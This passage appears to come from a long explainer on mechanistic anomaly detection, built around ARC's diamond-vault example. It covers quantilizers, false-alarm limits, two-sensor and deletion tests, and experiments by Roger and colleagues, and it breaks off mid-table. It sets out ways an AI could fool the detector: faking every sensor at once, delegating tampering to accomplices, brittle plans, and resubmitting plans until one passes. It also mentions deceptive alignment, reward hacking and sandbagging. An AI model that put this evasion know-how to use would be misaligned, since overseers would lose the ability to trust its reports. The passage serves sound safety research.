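*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a system to decline to answer. In ambiguity rejection, which is Chow's case, the system was trained on similar inputs but cannot tell which answer is right. In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training data for the system's answer to be reliable. A mechanistic anomaly detector is closer to novelty rejection, although it looks for unfamiliar mechanisms instead of unfamiliar inputs. A flag for unfamiliarity gives no direct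 estimate of q, so the overseer has to estimate it some other way and may have little more than a guess.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cautious design called a quantilizer, which requires no estimate of q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

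Picking from the top fraction f makes any particular action at most 1/f times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected cost also rises by a factor of at most 1/f. This holds for any cost, including those the designer didn't think of. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that no other strategy within the same cost limit achieves a higher expected score.

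A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) can show the effect. A model has three possible outputs. Two ordinary ones each have a probability of 49%, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of only 0.4, but a flaw in the scoring gives it the highest score, 0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48 for the others. Applying a quantilizer to these figures gives the following results:

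| How the system chooses | Chance of the flawed output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the original distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| At random from the top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| At random from the top tenth | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always the highest score | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection improves on the original distribution because it mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. Stronger selection makes the flawed output more common, and at the top 2% the quantilizer does no better than a system that always picks the highest-scoring output. The quantilizer relies only on the flawed output being rare in the trusted distribution, so it doesn't have to recognise that output.

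The same cap applies to good actions. If a brilliant plan has a one-in-a-million probability in the trusted distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000 tries. To choose it half the time, f would have to be two in a million, which would allow the expected harm to rise 500,000-fold. A plan with zero probability in the trusted distribution can never be chosen. MIRI acknowledged that avoiding extreme strategies reduces the benefits of very capable AI as well as the risks.

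*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when quantilization is worthwhile. The quantilizer's guarantee holds if the hidden part of an action's value can be very bad but not extremely good. If the trusted distribution has an expected hidden loss of k, and the quantilizer samples from the top fraction f of trusted actions, the guaranteed result is roughly its average score minus k/f. Suppose k is 0.05 and the average score is 0.6 for all trusted actions, 0.8 for the top half and 0.95 for the top tenth. The guaranteed result is then 0.55 for copying the trusted distribution, 0.70 for the top half and 0.45 for the top tenth. Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* says that some fairly common actions must be much better than average, or the system might as well imitate.

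Carey's experiments suggest that this condition can be hard to meet. He used three simple games in which a program could get a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In video pinball, for example, it could trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table indefinitely. In all three games, quantilizers trained on recordings of human players did better by the designer's standard than programs trained to maximise the score. But only one quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation, in a game with a simulated hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee. Carey pointed out that the trained programs only approximated true quantilizers, so the results do not contradict the theory, but they do show that the gain over imitation can easily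 disappear.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a harm depends on a particular sequence of ten actions, and a 0.1-quantilizer picks each action separately, that sequence can become up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI named repeated games as a weakness of basic quantilizers, along with situations where even ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute the resulting strategy efficiently, but that strategy still depends on the trusted distribution.

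Neither Chow's rule nor a quantilizer guarantees an overseer a competitive result. Suppose that only an elaborate and unfamiliar use of the robot arms can save the diamond. Under Chow's rule, the owner could take that action if its chance of being harmful were below G / (G + L), but the owner has no reliable way to estimate that chance. Using a quantilizer doesn't require that estimate, but the quantilizer will never choose the plan, however good, if nobody whose behaviour shaped the trusted distribution would have moved the arms that way.

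## Why might the most valuable actions be the ones flagged?

The elaborate use of the robot arms is a problem for the owner because it saves the diamond in a way that no trusted case did. Christiano raised this problem in an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, under the heading "Sometimes we want to do things for unusual reasons". He considered it more severe than the occasional false positive on an ordinary night.

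### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

His example reduces the vault to three possibilities:

1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
2. Somebody tries, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Somebody takes the diamond and tampers with the sensors.

The cameras show a diamond because it is there, both on a night without robbers and after a clever defence. Christiano believed that his method could probably tell tampering from a clever defence, which is what the owner needs. But it may also be able to tell a clever defence from a night without robbers. If the trusted set contains only nights when nobody attempted a theft, the normal reason for good footage is that no robber came. When one does come, the AI may know how to stop the theft, but the detector can flag the defence as readily as tampering.

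Under the scoring test from the same appendix, the defence and the tampering both score 0 because neither occurred in the trusted set. Christiano worried that the detector might "work too well".

The owner could add some robberies to the trusted set. That would help with defences the owner already recognises as honest, but the owner wanted an AI for defences they don't already recognise as honest.

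Even an ordinary defence can be flagged. Xu described an AI that has never met a robber and so has never built a wall. When it first needs one, a simple detector flags building the wall along with the plan to manipulate the sensors. Xu told Filan that the AI then "can't take any actions basically".

### Cures, chess games and nanobots

Vaniver, a commenter under the Alignment Research Center's post, argued that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. A diamond in a vault only has to stay where it is, and a trusted set can include any number of nights when it did. But a safe cure for a currently incurable cancer would be the first of its kind, so there are no earlier successes to compare it with.

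Christiano replied that the overseer wants the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't want the patient to remain healthy for the normal reason. The cure can therefore be completely new, provided that the patient looks healthy because they are healthy. Vaniver had partly anticipated this answer and gave a second example, the design of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that would collect its energy. Nobody has seen a working Dyson sphere, so the result is unfamiliar as well as the method, and the trusted set provides no normal reason for it to look right.

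New problems can also arrive without anyone asking for something new. Filan gave the example of a recent sort of coup attempt in Russia, which its leader called off after 24 hours. Xu thought an AI journalist could report this for familiar reasons, by describing what it saw in its camera footage. He compared it to a model that adds larger numbers than it has ever seen, using the same algorithm as before. Filan then imagined the AI as the Russian military command, deciding how to respond to a rebellion in its own army. A detector that flags the AI's response could leave it doing nothing useful during the crisis.

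The chess game is harder to excuse as familiar reasoning. The AI has so far protected the diamond by building walls, but the devil appears and tells it that it can keep the diamond safe only by playing chess against him. Xu first suggested that the detector could check only whether the plan's consequences look good for the normal reason, and ignore how the AI thought of the plan. The detector would then not flag the AI just for thinking about chess for the first time. But a wall keeps the diamond safe by blocking robbers, and winning a chess game keeps it safe in a different way, so the consequences also come about differently. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason but to be there for any reason, the same distinction Christiano drew for the patient.

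Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth. The AI might do something drastic to deflect it, or it might decide that people are too distracted to stop a robot rebellion. Both responses are new and prompted by the same emergency, so an overseer can't tell them apart by how unusual the situation is.

A former ARC researcher offered a case that makes even Xu's distinction hard to apply. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras are working and the diamond is safe, but it is unclear whether it stayed in the vault for the usual reason. The usual explanation for a steady image is that nothing large disturbed the diamond, and here something did. ARC's original post used that same explanation to rule out a thief's atom-by-atom replica, so a detector strict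 enough to catch the replica may also flag the rescue.

Some valuable actions would change the measurements. Filan imagined an AI that makes the people watching the cameras healthier, more focused or better at noticing small problems. This might change how closely their reports agree, and a detector could flag the change as tampering. Even making electronics more reliable might have this effect. Xu's baseline answer was for humans to make such upgrades themselves, slowly. If they add a sixth camera, the AI ignores it until they have used the other five to assemble a new trusted set that covers all six. He was unsure how to ask the AI to design a better camera.

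### When value and unfamiliarity go together

People build a trusted set from cases they can vouch for, but they want a powerful system largely for solutions they could not have found or judged themselves. If those solutions work through unfamiliar mechanisms, the detector will flag many of the actions that make the system worth having.

The most valuable action may be an unfamiliar one even if unfamiliar actions are no better on average. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 honest actions, of which 1,000 work through familiar mechanisms and 9,000 through unfamiliar ones, and the values of both kinds follow the same distribution. The best action will be unfamiliar 90% of the time because there are more unfamiliar actions.

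The overseer's loss from rejecting flagged actions depends on how the actions' values are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the 1,000 familiar actions is worth about 0.999 on average, and the best of all 10,000 about 0.9999. The detector flags the best action nine times out of ten, but rejecting the flagged actions loses only about 0.0009 on average. A vault might be like this if many different locks would stop nearly every robber.

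Suppose the values follow an exponential distribution, which has no ceiling and in which a few actions are worth far more than the rest. The best familiar action is then worth about 7.5 times as much as an average action, and the best action overall about 9.8 times. An overseer limited to familiar actions loses about 24% of the best action's value. Inventions and medical research seem closer to this case than to locks, since a few discoveries tend to be worth far more than the others.

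An action can also be valuable and new without having a new mechanism. An AI might do familiar work faster, more cheaply or with fewer mistakes, or it might bolt the same door at a better moment. Sometimes people can check an answer they could never have found and then add it to the trusted set, although the detector may still flag it the first time. The general argument is strongest for results that depend on a new method and that people cannot check.

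### How low can false alarms go if nothing changes?

Xu divides the problem into an in-distribution half and an out-of-distribution half. His estimate of one false positive in a million applies to the in-distribution half, where new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones. He expects a false positive rate of around 1/N for N trusted cases if overseers list the mechanisms that occurred in those cases and flag everything else. If a flagged case turns out to be harmless, they add its mechanism to the list.

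Statisticians have proved a similar result for detectors that give each case a strangeness score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) compares each new case with clean cases that were not used to build the detector. Suppose the overseer sets aside N such cases and flags a new one only if it scores as stranger than all of them. If the new case is harmless and comes from the same distribution, it is no more likely than any of the others to be the strangest, so the chance of a false positive is at most 1/(N + 1). With 999,999 cases set aside, that chance is at most one in a million, however crude the score is.

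This is an average over all the trusted sets the overseer might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can do worse, and they provide a stricter test for overseers who need assurance about their particular set. For a million cases and a continuous score, about 5% of trusted sets will give a true rate above three in a million.

Xu's rule flags every mechanism that isn't on the list, so its false positive rate also depends on how many harmless mechanisms exist. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study the chance that the next item sampled will be of a kind that has not yet appeared. If there are K kinds and N independent samples, the expected chance is at most K/(eN) when N is larger than K, and at most e^(−N/K) otherwise, where e is about 2.718. Treating each harmless mechanism as a kind gives these limits for a million trusted cases:

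| Number of harmless mechanisms | Highest expected share of harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% |
| 10,000,000 | 90% |

It is therefore realistic for the detector to flag harmless cases at a rate of roughly 1/N when harmless behaviour uses only a few mechanisms. If there are as many mechanisms as trusted cases, it could flag more than a third of harmless cases, even though nothing about the world has changed. Berend and Kontorovich also proved that if the number of mechanisms can be infinite, no limit on this rate holds for every distribution.

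An overseer who doesn't know K can still estimate the rate by calculating the share of trusted cases whose mechanism occurred exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. If 5,000 of a million trusted cases each had a mechanism that no other case shared, the overseer should expect Xu's rule to flag about 0.5% of new harmless cases.

The strangeness test keeps its false-alarm rate near 1/N even when there are very many harmless mechanisms. But the cases set aside will then include many unfamiliar mechanisms, which raises the level of strangeness needed for a flag. New harmless mechanisms mostly pass, but so does tampering unless it is stranger than every case set aside. When harmless behaviour is this varied, an overseer cannot flag everything unfamiliar and still have very few false alarms.

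### When conditions change

None of these limits applies once new cases stop resembling the trusted ones. Suppose the trusted set is a million nights without a theft attempt, and then robbers start coming one night in ten. If the AI stops every robber by a method the detector has never seen, the detector flags 10% of all nights, and every flag is a false positive. Collecting a billion more nights without a theft attempt would not help, because none of them would include an example of the AI stopping a robber.

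Even if the robbers behave as they always have, searching for the best action also changes the distribution of actions, so a low false positive rate on ordinary actions may not carry over to the actions the AI would choose.

Xu thinks it is fine to flag everything unfamiliar if things change slowly, the AI doesn't need to take novel actions that people don't understand, and people have time to inspect each flag. The vault's owner doesn't meet the last two conditions, because more time wouldn't make the robot arms' movements easier to follow. Xu thought a solution that worked only in unchanging conditions would be of little use for eliciting latent knowledge. He also thought researchers who solved the problem for unchanging conditions would probably solve it for changing ones too, but that they would most likely solve neither.

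### How unusual is too unusual?

People who have worked on the proposal at ARC agree that a detector built only from trusted examples would flag some harmless surprises, such as the battle between nanobots, but they disagree about how often this would happen. The former researcher who came up with that battle expects false alarms constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brings a somewhat different type of drill. Others at ARC expect them only when something more outlandish happens.

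This again depends largely on how finely the detector divides mechanisms. A new drill changes nothing if the mechanism is "a strong door keeps the robber out", but it may set off an alarm if the mechanism is "this steel resists that kind of drill bit". In the table, a detector with a million trusted cases would flag at most about one harmless case in 27,000, on average, if it sorts harmless behaviour into 100 broad mechanisms, but could flag nine in ten if it uses ten million narrow ones. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, so a new drill could raise the rate further.

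The optimists need a division that is broad enough to pass the new drill but still catches tampering. No one has shown whether such a division exists.

To settle the dispute, people would need an algorithm they could run on both the drill and the nanobots, and nobody has one. The former researcher even doubts that the disagreement is meaningful without it, since no one has specified what the detector would do. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks as fully as it wants to. Experimenters can count the false alarms of the simpler detectors they have built, but those counts may be weak evidence about a detector that works from full explanations.

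### Superhuman results by familiar means

Christiano gave several reasons to pursue the approach despite this problem. The most important, in his view, was that researchers might repair the detector so that it allows a clever defence but still catches tampering. He also argued that an AI could achieve superhuman results even with an unrepaired detector. In many cases, he wrote, it could carry out solutions that no human could understand, as long as the mechanism that makes the diamond appear on camera stays the same. How widely this holds would depend on how the AI's reasoning is organised internally.

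The vault example offers some support for this. Suppose the trusted set includes nights when a locked door stopped a robber. The AI now faces a gang of robbers in a building with a thousand doors, and it locks and unlocks them in a sequence that no person could plan or follow. At each turn a locked door stops one of the robbers, so the gang never reaches the diamond. Although the plan is superhuman, it works for a familiar reason, so there is no obvious reason for the detector to flag it. Similarly, an AI might design a far better drug than any chemist could, and the drug might still work by blocking the same growth signal as older drugs.

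But the reply doesn't ensure that the clever defence in Christiano's own example passes. The diamond appears on camera because it is there, just as on a peaceful night, but the detector may still flag the defence because it responds to how the diamond came to be safe as well as how it came to be on camera. If a detector could respond only to the last step, from the diamond to the camera, the defence would pass, and so would the chess game and the cure. How much superhuman behaviour gets through therefore depends on where the detector draws the line between the two steps, which is the part that needs repair.

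Longer plans are also more likely to contain an unfamiliar step. Suppose a plan has 1,000 necessary steps, each with an independent 0.1% chance of relying on a mechanism that never occurred in the trusted set. The chance that every step is familiar is only about 37%. In the other 63% of cases, no set of familiar reasons fully explains the result, so the detector can flag the whole plan because of a single step. An AI could look for a version of the plan without that step, but keeping every step familiar gets harder as plans become more complicated.

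Superhuman results may also not be competitive. The AI that locks the doors so skilfully may outperform any human guard and still lose to a gang with nanobots. If robbers can find out which defences the detector lets through, they will prepare for those, and the owner will have to reject the defences that would surprise them.

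## Can a detector pass new methods and still catch tampering?

Xu's formula requires the diamond to appear on camera for a normal reason, but allows it to be safe for any reason. To apply the formula, someone has to specify where one explanation ends and the other begins, but nobody can locate "the diamond is safe" inside the predictor.

### Why one sensor is not enough

Suppose the vault has a single camera and the trusted set contains only nights without a robbery. No robber comes, so the diamond is safe, so light from it reaches the lens, so the camera shows a diamond. Every link in this chain holds on every trusted night, so the detector has no basis for picking one as the normal reason. If it uses "no robber came", it flags every defence, and if it uses "the right pattern of light reaches the lens", it passes a screen held in front of the camera. The Alignment Research Center concluded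 that the problem does not seem fixable with one sensor, because nothing distinguishes one part of the causal path from another.

The search for the causes of strange data has a similar limit. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) studied how to tell a faulty reading from a real change, for example whether a pressure gauge at an industrial plant is broken or the pressure has actually shifted. In their model, a faulty reading affects nothing else, but a real change also affects whatever depends on the pressure. An analyst can therefore check whether those other quantities fit the strange reading or a normal one. If nothing depends on the pressure, and a faulty reading and a real change would produce the same spread of values, the analyst cannot tell from the data which one occurred.

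Their method also assumes that faults are rare and independent, so it prefers explanations with one fault to those with several. This assumption fits broken gauges better than tampering by robbers, who have good reason to fake all the readings at once.

### Two sensors with a common cause

The Alignment Research Center's fix adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate both respond to the diamond, so the detector can trace their readings back to the nearest shared cause. On the trusted set, that cause is "the diamond is safe". A new defence acts earlier in the causal chain, so it should not affect the detector's verdict. A robber who tampers with the camera and the plate bypasses the shared cause.

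Xu gave Filan an example in which the diamond is there in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases. But both are on in 50% of cases, because the diamond turns them both on. The difference, 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, is the covariance of the two sensors. A fact that is true half the time has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25, so the presence or absence of the diamond accounts for all of the covariance. Any good explanation of the trusted cases has to include the diamond's connection to both sensors.

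The detector uses the idea behind Christiano's ε test, that an explanation may leave out whatever hardly matters on the trusted set. When both sensors show a diamond in a new case, the detector looks for an explanation that does three things:

1. It accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set, say 99.9%.
2. It accounts for the camera's reading in the new case and, separately, for the plate's reading.
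3. It fails to account for both sensors being on together in the new case.

If the detector finds such an explanation, it flags the case. The second condition is what lets new methods through, as the table shows.

| Link in the explanation | Night of a clever defence | Night of tampering with both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| A safe diamond turns on both sensors together | Must stay | Must stay, but the diamond is gone |
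| The defence keeps the diamond safe | Must stay | Plays no part |
| Tampering turns on the camera | Plays no part | Must stay |
| Tampering turns on the plate | Plays no part | Must stay |
| Tampering turns on both sensors together | May go | May go |
| Result | Passes | Flagged |

Any explanation of either sensor's reading on the night of the defence has to include the defence, however new it is. The defence makes the diamond safe, and the explanation already includes the link from a safe diamond to both sensors, because it was needed to explain the trusted cases. The explanation therefore accounts for the sensors' agreement, and the detector flags nothing.

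Tampering has no such link. Suppose the predictor gives tampering with both sensors a probability of one in 10,000 across the trusted cases. An explanation that leaves out this combination loses only 0.02% of the cases in which both sensors are on, well within the 0.1% allowance. But it loses all of the agreement between the sensors tonight, so the detector flags the case.

Xu illustrated the difference with five levers that cost a dollar each to flip. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest way to turn on both sensors would choose the fourth and fifth levers, for two dollars. A detector that flagged everything unfamiliar could reject both this plan and the wall. The two-sensor test rejects the two-dollar plan but still allows the wall, for three dollars.

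The third condition sounds contradictory, as Xu admitted, because it requires an explanation to cover each reading but not the pair, and if the camera is on and the plate is on, then both are on. He answered that an explanation need not include every conclusion that follows logically from it. Throughout the trusted set, assuming that the two sensors never malfunction together would hardly ever have led to a wrong prediction. The detector retains that assumption and flags cases that violate it.

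Roger and colleagues offer a more intuitive version, in which an assistant knows only how the predictor works on trusted cases. The assistant examines how the predictor arrived at the first measurement, then guesses the others. In an honest case, the assistant recognises the step that normally works out whether the diamond is there, and guesses that the other measurements will show a diamond too. If there was tampering, the predictor arrives at the first measurement in an unfamiliar way, so the assistant can't tell what the others will show. This works only if the predictor uses the same internal step for all the measurements and for both easy and hard cases. Roger and colleagues were not sure that it would.

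Filan pointed out that tampering can also have a common cause. If an AI is good at getting what it wants, then "the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond" explains both readings. Xu replied that an explanation needs more detail than that, because the AI still had to manipulate one sensor and then the other to get the result it wanted. He said he was not sure how accurate this answer was.

A fake diamond of the right weight raises the same difficulty in a physical form, because one object triggers both sensors. If the predictor represents the fake separately from the real diamond, the explanation can leave out the link from the fake to both sensors, and the detector flags the swap. But the predictor might instead predict both readings from a single feature, "an object that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate". The trusted cases would then force the explanation to include the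 link from that feature to the sensors, and the fake would pass. More kinds of sensor would help narrow down which object the owner means. The Alignment Research Center expected the real world to provide far richer relationships than a camera and a plate, but it worked through only this simple case.

In 2022 ARC thought the construction could plausibly work for simple explanations that track averages, variances and covariances through a model. Whether it works more generally depends on what an explanation is, and ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it could answer that question.

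### When two mechanisms look the same from inside

The two-sensor test also assumes that a detector can separate an honest mechanism from a tampering one by examining the predictor. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center uses prime numbers to show how this could fail. Fermat's test for whether a number n is prime is to pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some a. For example, 15 fails with a = 2 because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8, not 2. But Carmichael numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), pass for every a even though they aren't prime.

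In the analogy, passing the test corresponds to good footage, a prime to a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number to tampering. Suppose somebody uses Fermat's test to search for a large prime with an unusual property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the search may well return a Carmichael number. Looking more closely at the calculation might not help, since it doesn't show whether the number has factors. Better tests exist, but mathematicians didn't have them until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from Fermat's.

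A predictor of this kind would not "know" whether the diamond was safe. ARC had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no efficient method could tell apart, but Christiano still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If no such version exists, a detector will need to use some further property of tampering.

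### Removing part of the plan

One such property is that tampering is often visible when only part of it is carried out. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who imagined the battle between nanobots, describes a test based on this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. The overseer deletes some of the actions in a plan and asks the predictor what the cameras would then show. If the plan was to tamper, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty stand. An honest defence with actions missing may let the robber take the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone.

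Here is the test on two small plans, on a night when a robber will use any opening:

| Actions left in the plan | Bolt the door and bar the window | Fake camera 1 and fake camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show a diamond | Both cameras show a diamond |
| Only the first | Both show an empty stand | Only camera 1 shows a diamond |
| Only the second | Both show an empty stand | Only camera 2 shows a diamond |
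| Neither | Both show an empty stand | Both show an empty stand |

The test doesn't use a normal reason, so it doesn't penalise novelty. If the AI defends the diamond with nanobots, removing half of them might lose the diamond, but it shouldn't make the cameras disagree. The overseer also doesn't have to look inside the predictor, so a Fermat-like predictor could still reveal tampering through its forecasts. Of all the repairs, this one comes closest to passing new methods while catching tampering. Matolcsi called it a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but gave four reasons for doubt.

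Matolcsi's main doubt is that nobody knows how to run the test. If the AI wrote its plans in English, an overseer could delete half the sentences, but a powerful AI might encode its plan in a form that people can't read, with no obvious boundaries between actions. He expects that rough deletions would still reveal something, and that adding random noise to the AI's internal activity might too. He supports experiments of both kinds but doesn't see what they have to do with ARC's search for explanations. The test looked to him like something ARC added after realising that the original proposal would not cope with new situations.

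The number of possible deletions is also enormous. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, so 20 actions give about a million and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Matolcsi was not very worried about this, because a good search doesn't have to try them all. He is clearly right in the simplest case, where faking each camera requires its own sequence of steps and every step is necessary. Removing any one step then spoils one fake picture and leaves the other intact, so an overseer could find the disagreement in a 300-step plan with at most 300 forecasts. But if the AI faked each camera in two independent ways, no single deletion would spoil either picture, and the overseer would have to remove steps in combination.

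Delegation is harder to deal with because the camera footage can be coherent even when only part of the plan is left. An AI might pay people to tamper with the cameras, or build another AI to do it. With half of a plan to hire somebody, usually nobody is hired, and the cameras correctly show an empty stand. If enough of the plan is left for the hiring to go ahead, the accomplices fake every camera, and the footage is coherent again.

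ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understood it, is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the accomplices tamper with camera 1" and "the accomplices tamper with camera 2", and deleting only one of these would bring the disagreement back. But the explanation of an honest defence also includes facts such as gravity being constant, and Matolcsi had no idea what deleting that fact would do. If the sensors were a camera and a pressure plate, deleting it could cause a false alarm, because the diamond would still be visible but would no longer press on the plate.

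ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms treats delegation in general as less of a problem. It argues that overseers can watch for attempts to create or recruit outside agents, and that researchers shouldn't abandon an approach early because of examples involving such agents. The agents must themselves do something to tamper, so a method that works without delegation may also work with it.

Matolcsi's last objection is that the test can flag an honest AI when its opponent tampers. Suppose the robber plans to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, and the AI guards the diamond and each camera against him. If we delete the actions that guard the diamond and camera 1, the robber takes the diamond and fakes camera 1, while camera 2 shows the empty stand. The cameras disagree, so the test flags the AI's honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution. Roger and colleagues noticed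 the same problem in their own work but thought tampering by outsiders would not matter in most scenarios.

It would matter a great deal in a contest. An AI that faces capable opponents has to protect its owner's sensors as well as its owner's property, and the test would count that protection against the AI. Honest maintenance could cause the same problem without an opponent. If the plan includes repairing a broken camera, deleting the repair leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other showing nothing.

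### Keeping away from visible tampering

Another proposal is for developers to penalise an action according to how closely it resembles one with an impossible result. Covert tampering may share most of its steps with tampering that anyone could spot. To put a false picture on a camera, for example, an AI has to specify the picture somewhere, and a small change to that specification might make the camera show something physically impossible. An overseer could recognise that result as nonsense even without understanding the original plan.

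ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that tampering may be brittle, so that any small change to the plan results in no tampering at all. In its most extreme example, an AI starts by installing a device that checks a code computed from its next 50,000 actions and cuts power to its motors if the code doesn't match. Changing action 34,279 then stops the AI from moving, and the camera shows nothing odd. In a more realistic version, the environment is so chaotic that a different action at step 17 changes what is possible at step 140. Covert and visible tampering might then share an abstract similarity that an AI could use, but involve very different sequences of movements.

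Brittle plans would undermine the deletion test too. If any one of the later actions is removed, the device shuts the AI down before it can fake only one camera. An overseer who removed both the device and one of the fakes would see the cameras disagree, but the AI could guard against this by installing several devices.

The penalty would also restrict what an AI can do. It applies wherever a moderate number of steps could lead to bizarre observations, whether or not anyone intends to take them. An AI that repairs cameras or installs display screens is always a few movements away from making one show nonsense, so it would be penalized for ordinary work. In the discussion under the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, the penalty's proposer accepted that it would somewhat restrict the range of tasks, but thought it would still be much less conservative than penalties on every large effect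 an AI has on the world. People could also lift the penalty from any area they came to understand, by judging the actions there directly, but this does little for an overseer who wanted to avoid having to understand the actions.

### Versions that researchers have tried

Roger and colleagues used their vault programs to test exclusion fine-tuning, a training method that resembles the two-sensor construction. Their model forecasts each of the three measurements and makes a separate overall forecast of whether all three will be positive. The difficult cases are untrusted programs with three positive measurements, because some of these keep the diamond and others only tamper with the measurements. Exclusion fine-tuning leaves these programs out when training the overall forecast but includes them when training the three individual forecasts. The model has to learn how tampering affects each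 measurement, but never has to connect tampering with the overall result. This is meant to make the overall forecast depend only on whether the diamond is still there.

Roger and colleagues scored the method by how often it ranked a program that kept the diamond above one that faked it. Guessing would score 50%, and exclusion fine-tuning scored 89%. This is encouraging because the programs that kept the diamond included actions that never appeared in the trusted set.

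However, the method may not have worked for the intended reason. A simpler version that dropped the difficult programs from training did just as well, at 90%, even though it lacked the feature that was supposed to separate the diamond from the tampering. Roger and colleagues also showed that the method could fail if the model works out its overall forecast from the three individual ones instead of directly from the diamond, because whatever it has learned about tampering carries over. Exclusion fine-tuning did poorly on a second set of tasks, stories in which an AI either makes a profit or deceives an auditor. On a third set, which asked whether short computer functions were correct, simpler methods beat it.

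Their most successful technique, probing for evidence of tampering, is closer to the deletion test. It uses cases in which tampering has partly failed, so nobody has to delete anything. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise programs whose measurements disagreed. They then applied it to programs whose measurements all looked good. The probe scored 93% on the vault programs. On the stories, it outperformed the other techniques but was far from perfect. It failed on the computer functions. A faulty function often passes some tests and fails others even when nobody has tampered with it, so disagreement is weak evidence of tampering.

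These scores do not test Matolcsi's point about an honest AI with a tampering opponent. The scoring excluded vault programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without the diamond. Cases that combine an honest defence with attempted tampering would often be excluded for this reason.

Later work has mostly returned to the original question. In 2026, Keenan and colleagues built a detector that uses influence functions, which estimate how strongly two examples depend on the same parts of a model. It flags an output when the mechanism behind it appears to be missing from the trusted set. This may be a better way to measure whether a mechanism is new, but the detector has no separate way to pass mechanisms that are new and honest.

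### ARC's current position

ARC has spent much of its effort on an easier problem that avoids the question of what counts as a good new method. Matolcsi describes a slow model that its developers trust and a fast model that they do not. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would have given. The fast model can use any method, however strange, if its answers match. The detector has to notice a mismatch without running the slow model, which would take too long.

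Matolcsi doubts that this helps. In his example, the slow model plays chess by checking every possible continuation, and the fast one is a strong chess program. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how to match the program's internal activity to steps in an exhaustive search, or how to use that correspondence to detect when the program loses on purpose. He concludes that ARC would still have to solve the general problem.

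By 2026, the main plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer depended on a detector. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, using the structure that researchers observe as the model trains, and then to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, an optional part of the plan, while it works on why models perform well. There is not yet a well-defined conjecture for a mathematician to prove or refute.

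The post treats detection as important. A working detector would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only until it can get away with something else, and reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It might also help ARC decide what to train a model towards, by separating worlds that are good from worlds that only look good because somebody hacked the cameras. ARC's main plan still needs a way to make that distinction, and its researchers have spent very little time on it recently.

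## What gets through when the search continues until something passes?

Even with these repairs, a detector will probably flag some honest defences that the owner needs. The owner can then keep asking the AI for new plans until one passes. Rejecting a flagged plan makes sense only if the alternative is safer, and a plan that passes after many rejections may be one that the detector should have flagged.

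### Ten thousand plans

Suppose the AI can propose 10,000 plans after which the diamond looks safe. Most of them tamper with the sensors. The detector catches nearly all the tampering and passes nearly all the familiar honest plans, but it also flags most of the honest plans that use new methods:

| Kind of plan | Number | Share flagged | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 9,000 | 99% | 90 |
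| Honest and new | 900 | 90% | 90 |
| Honest and familiar | 100 | 1% | 99 |

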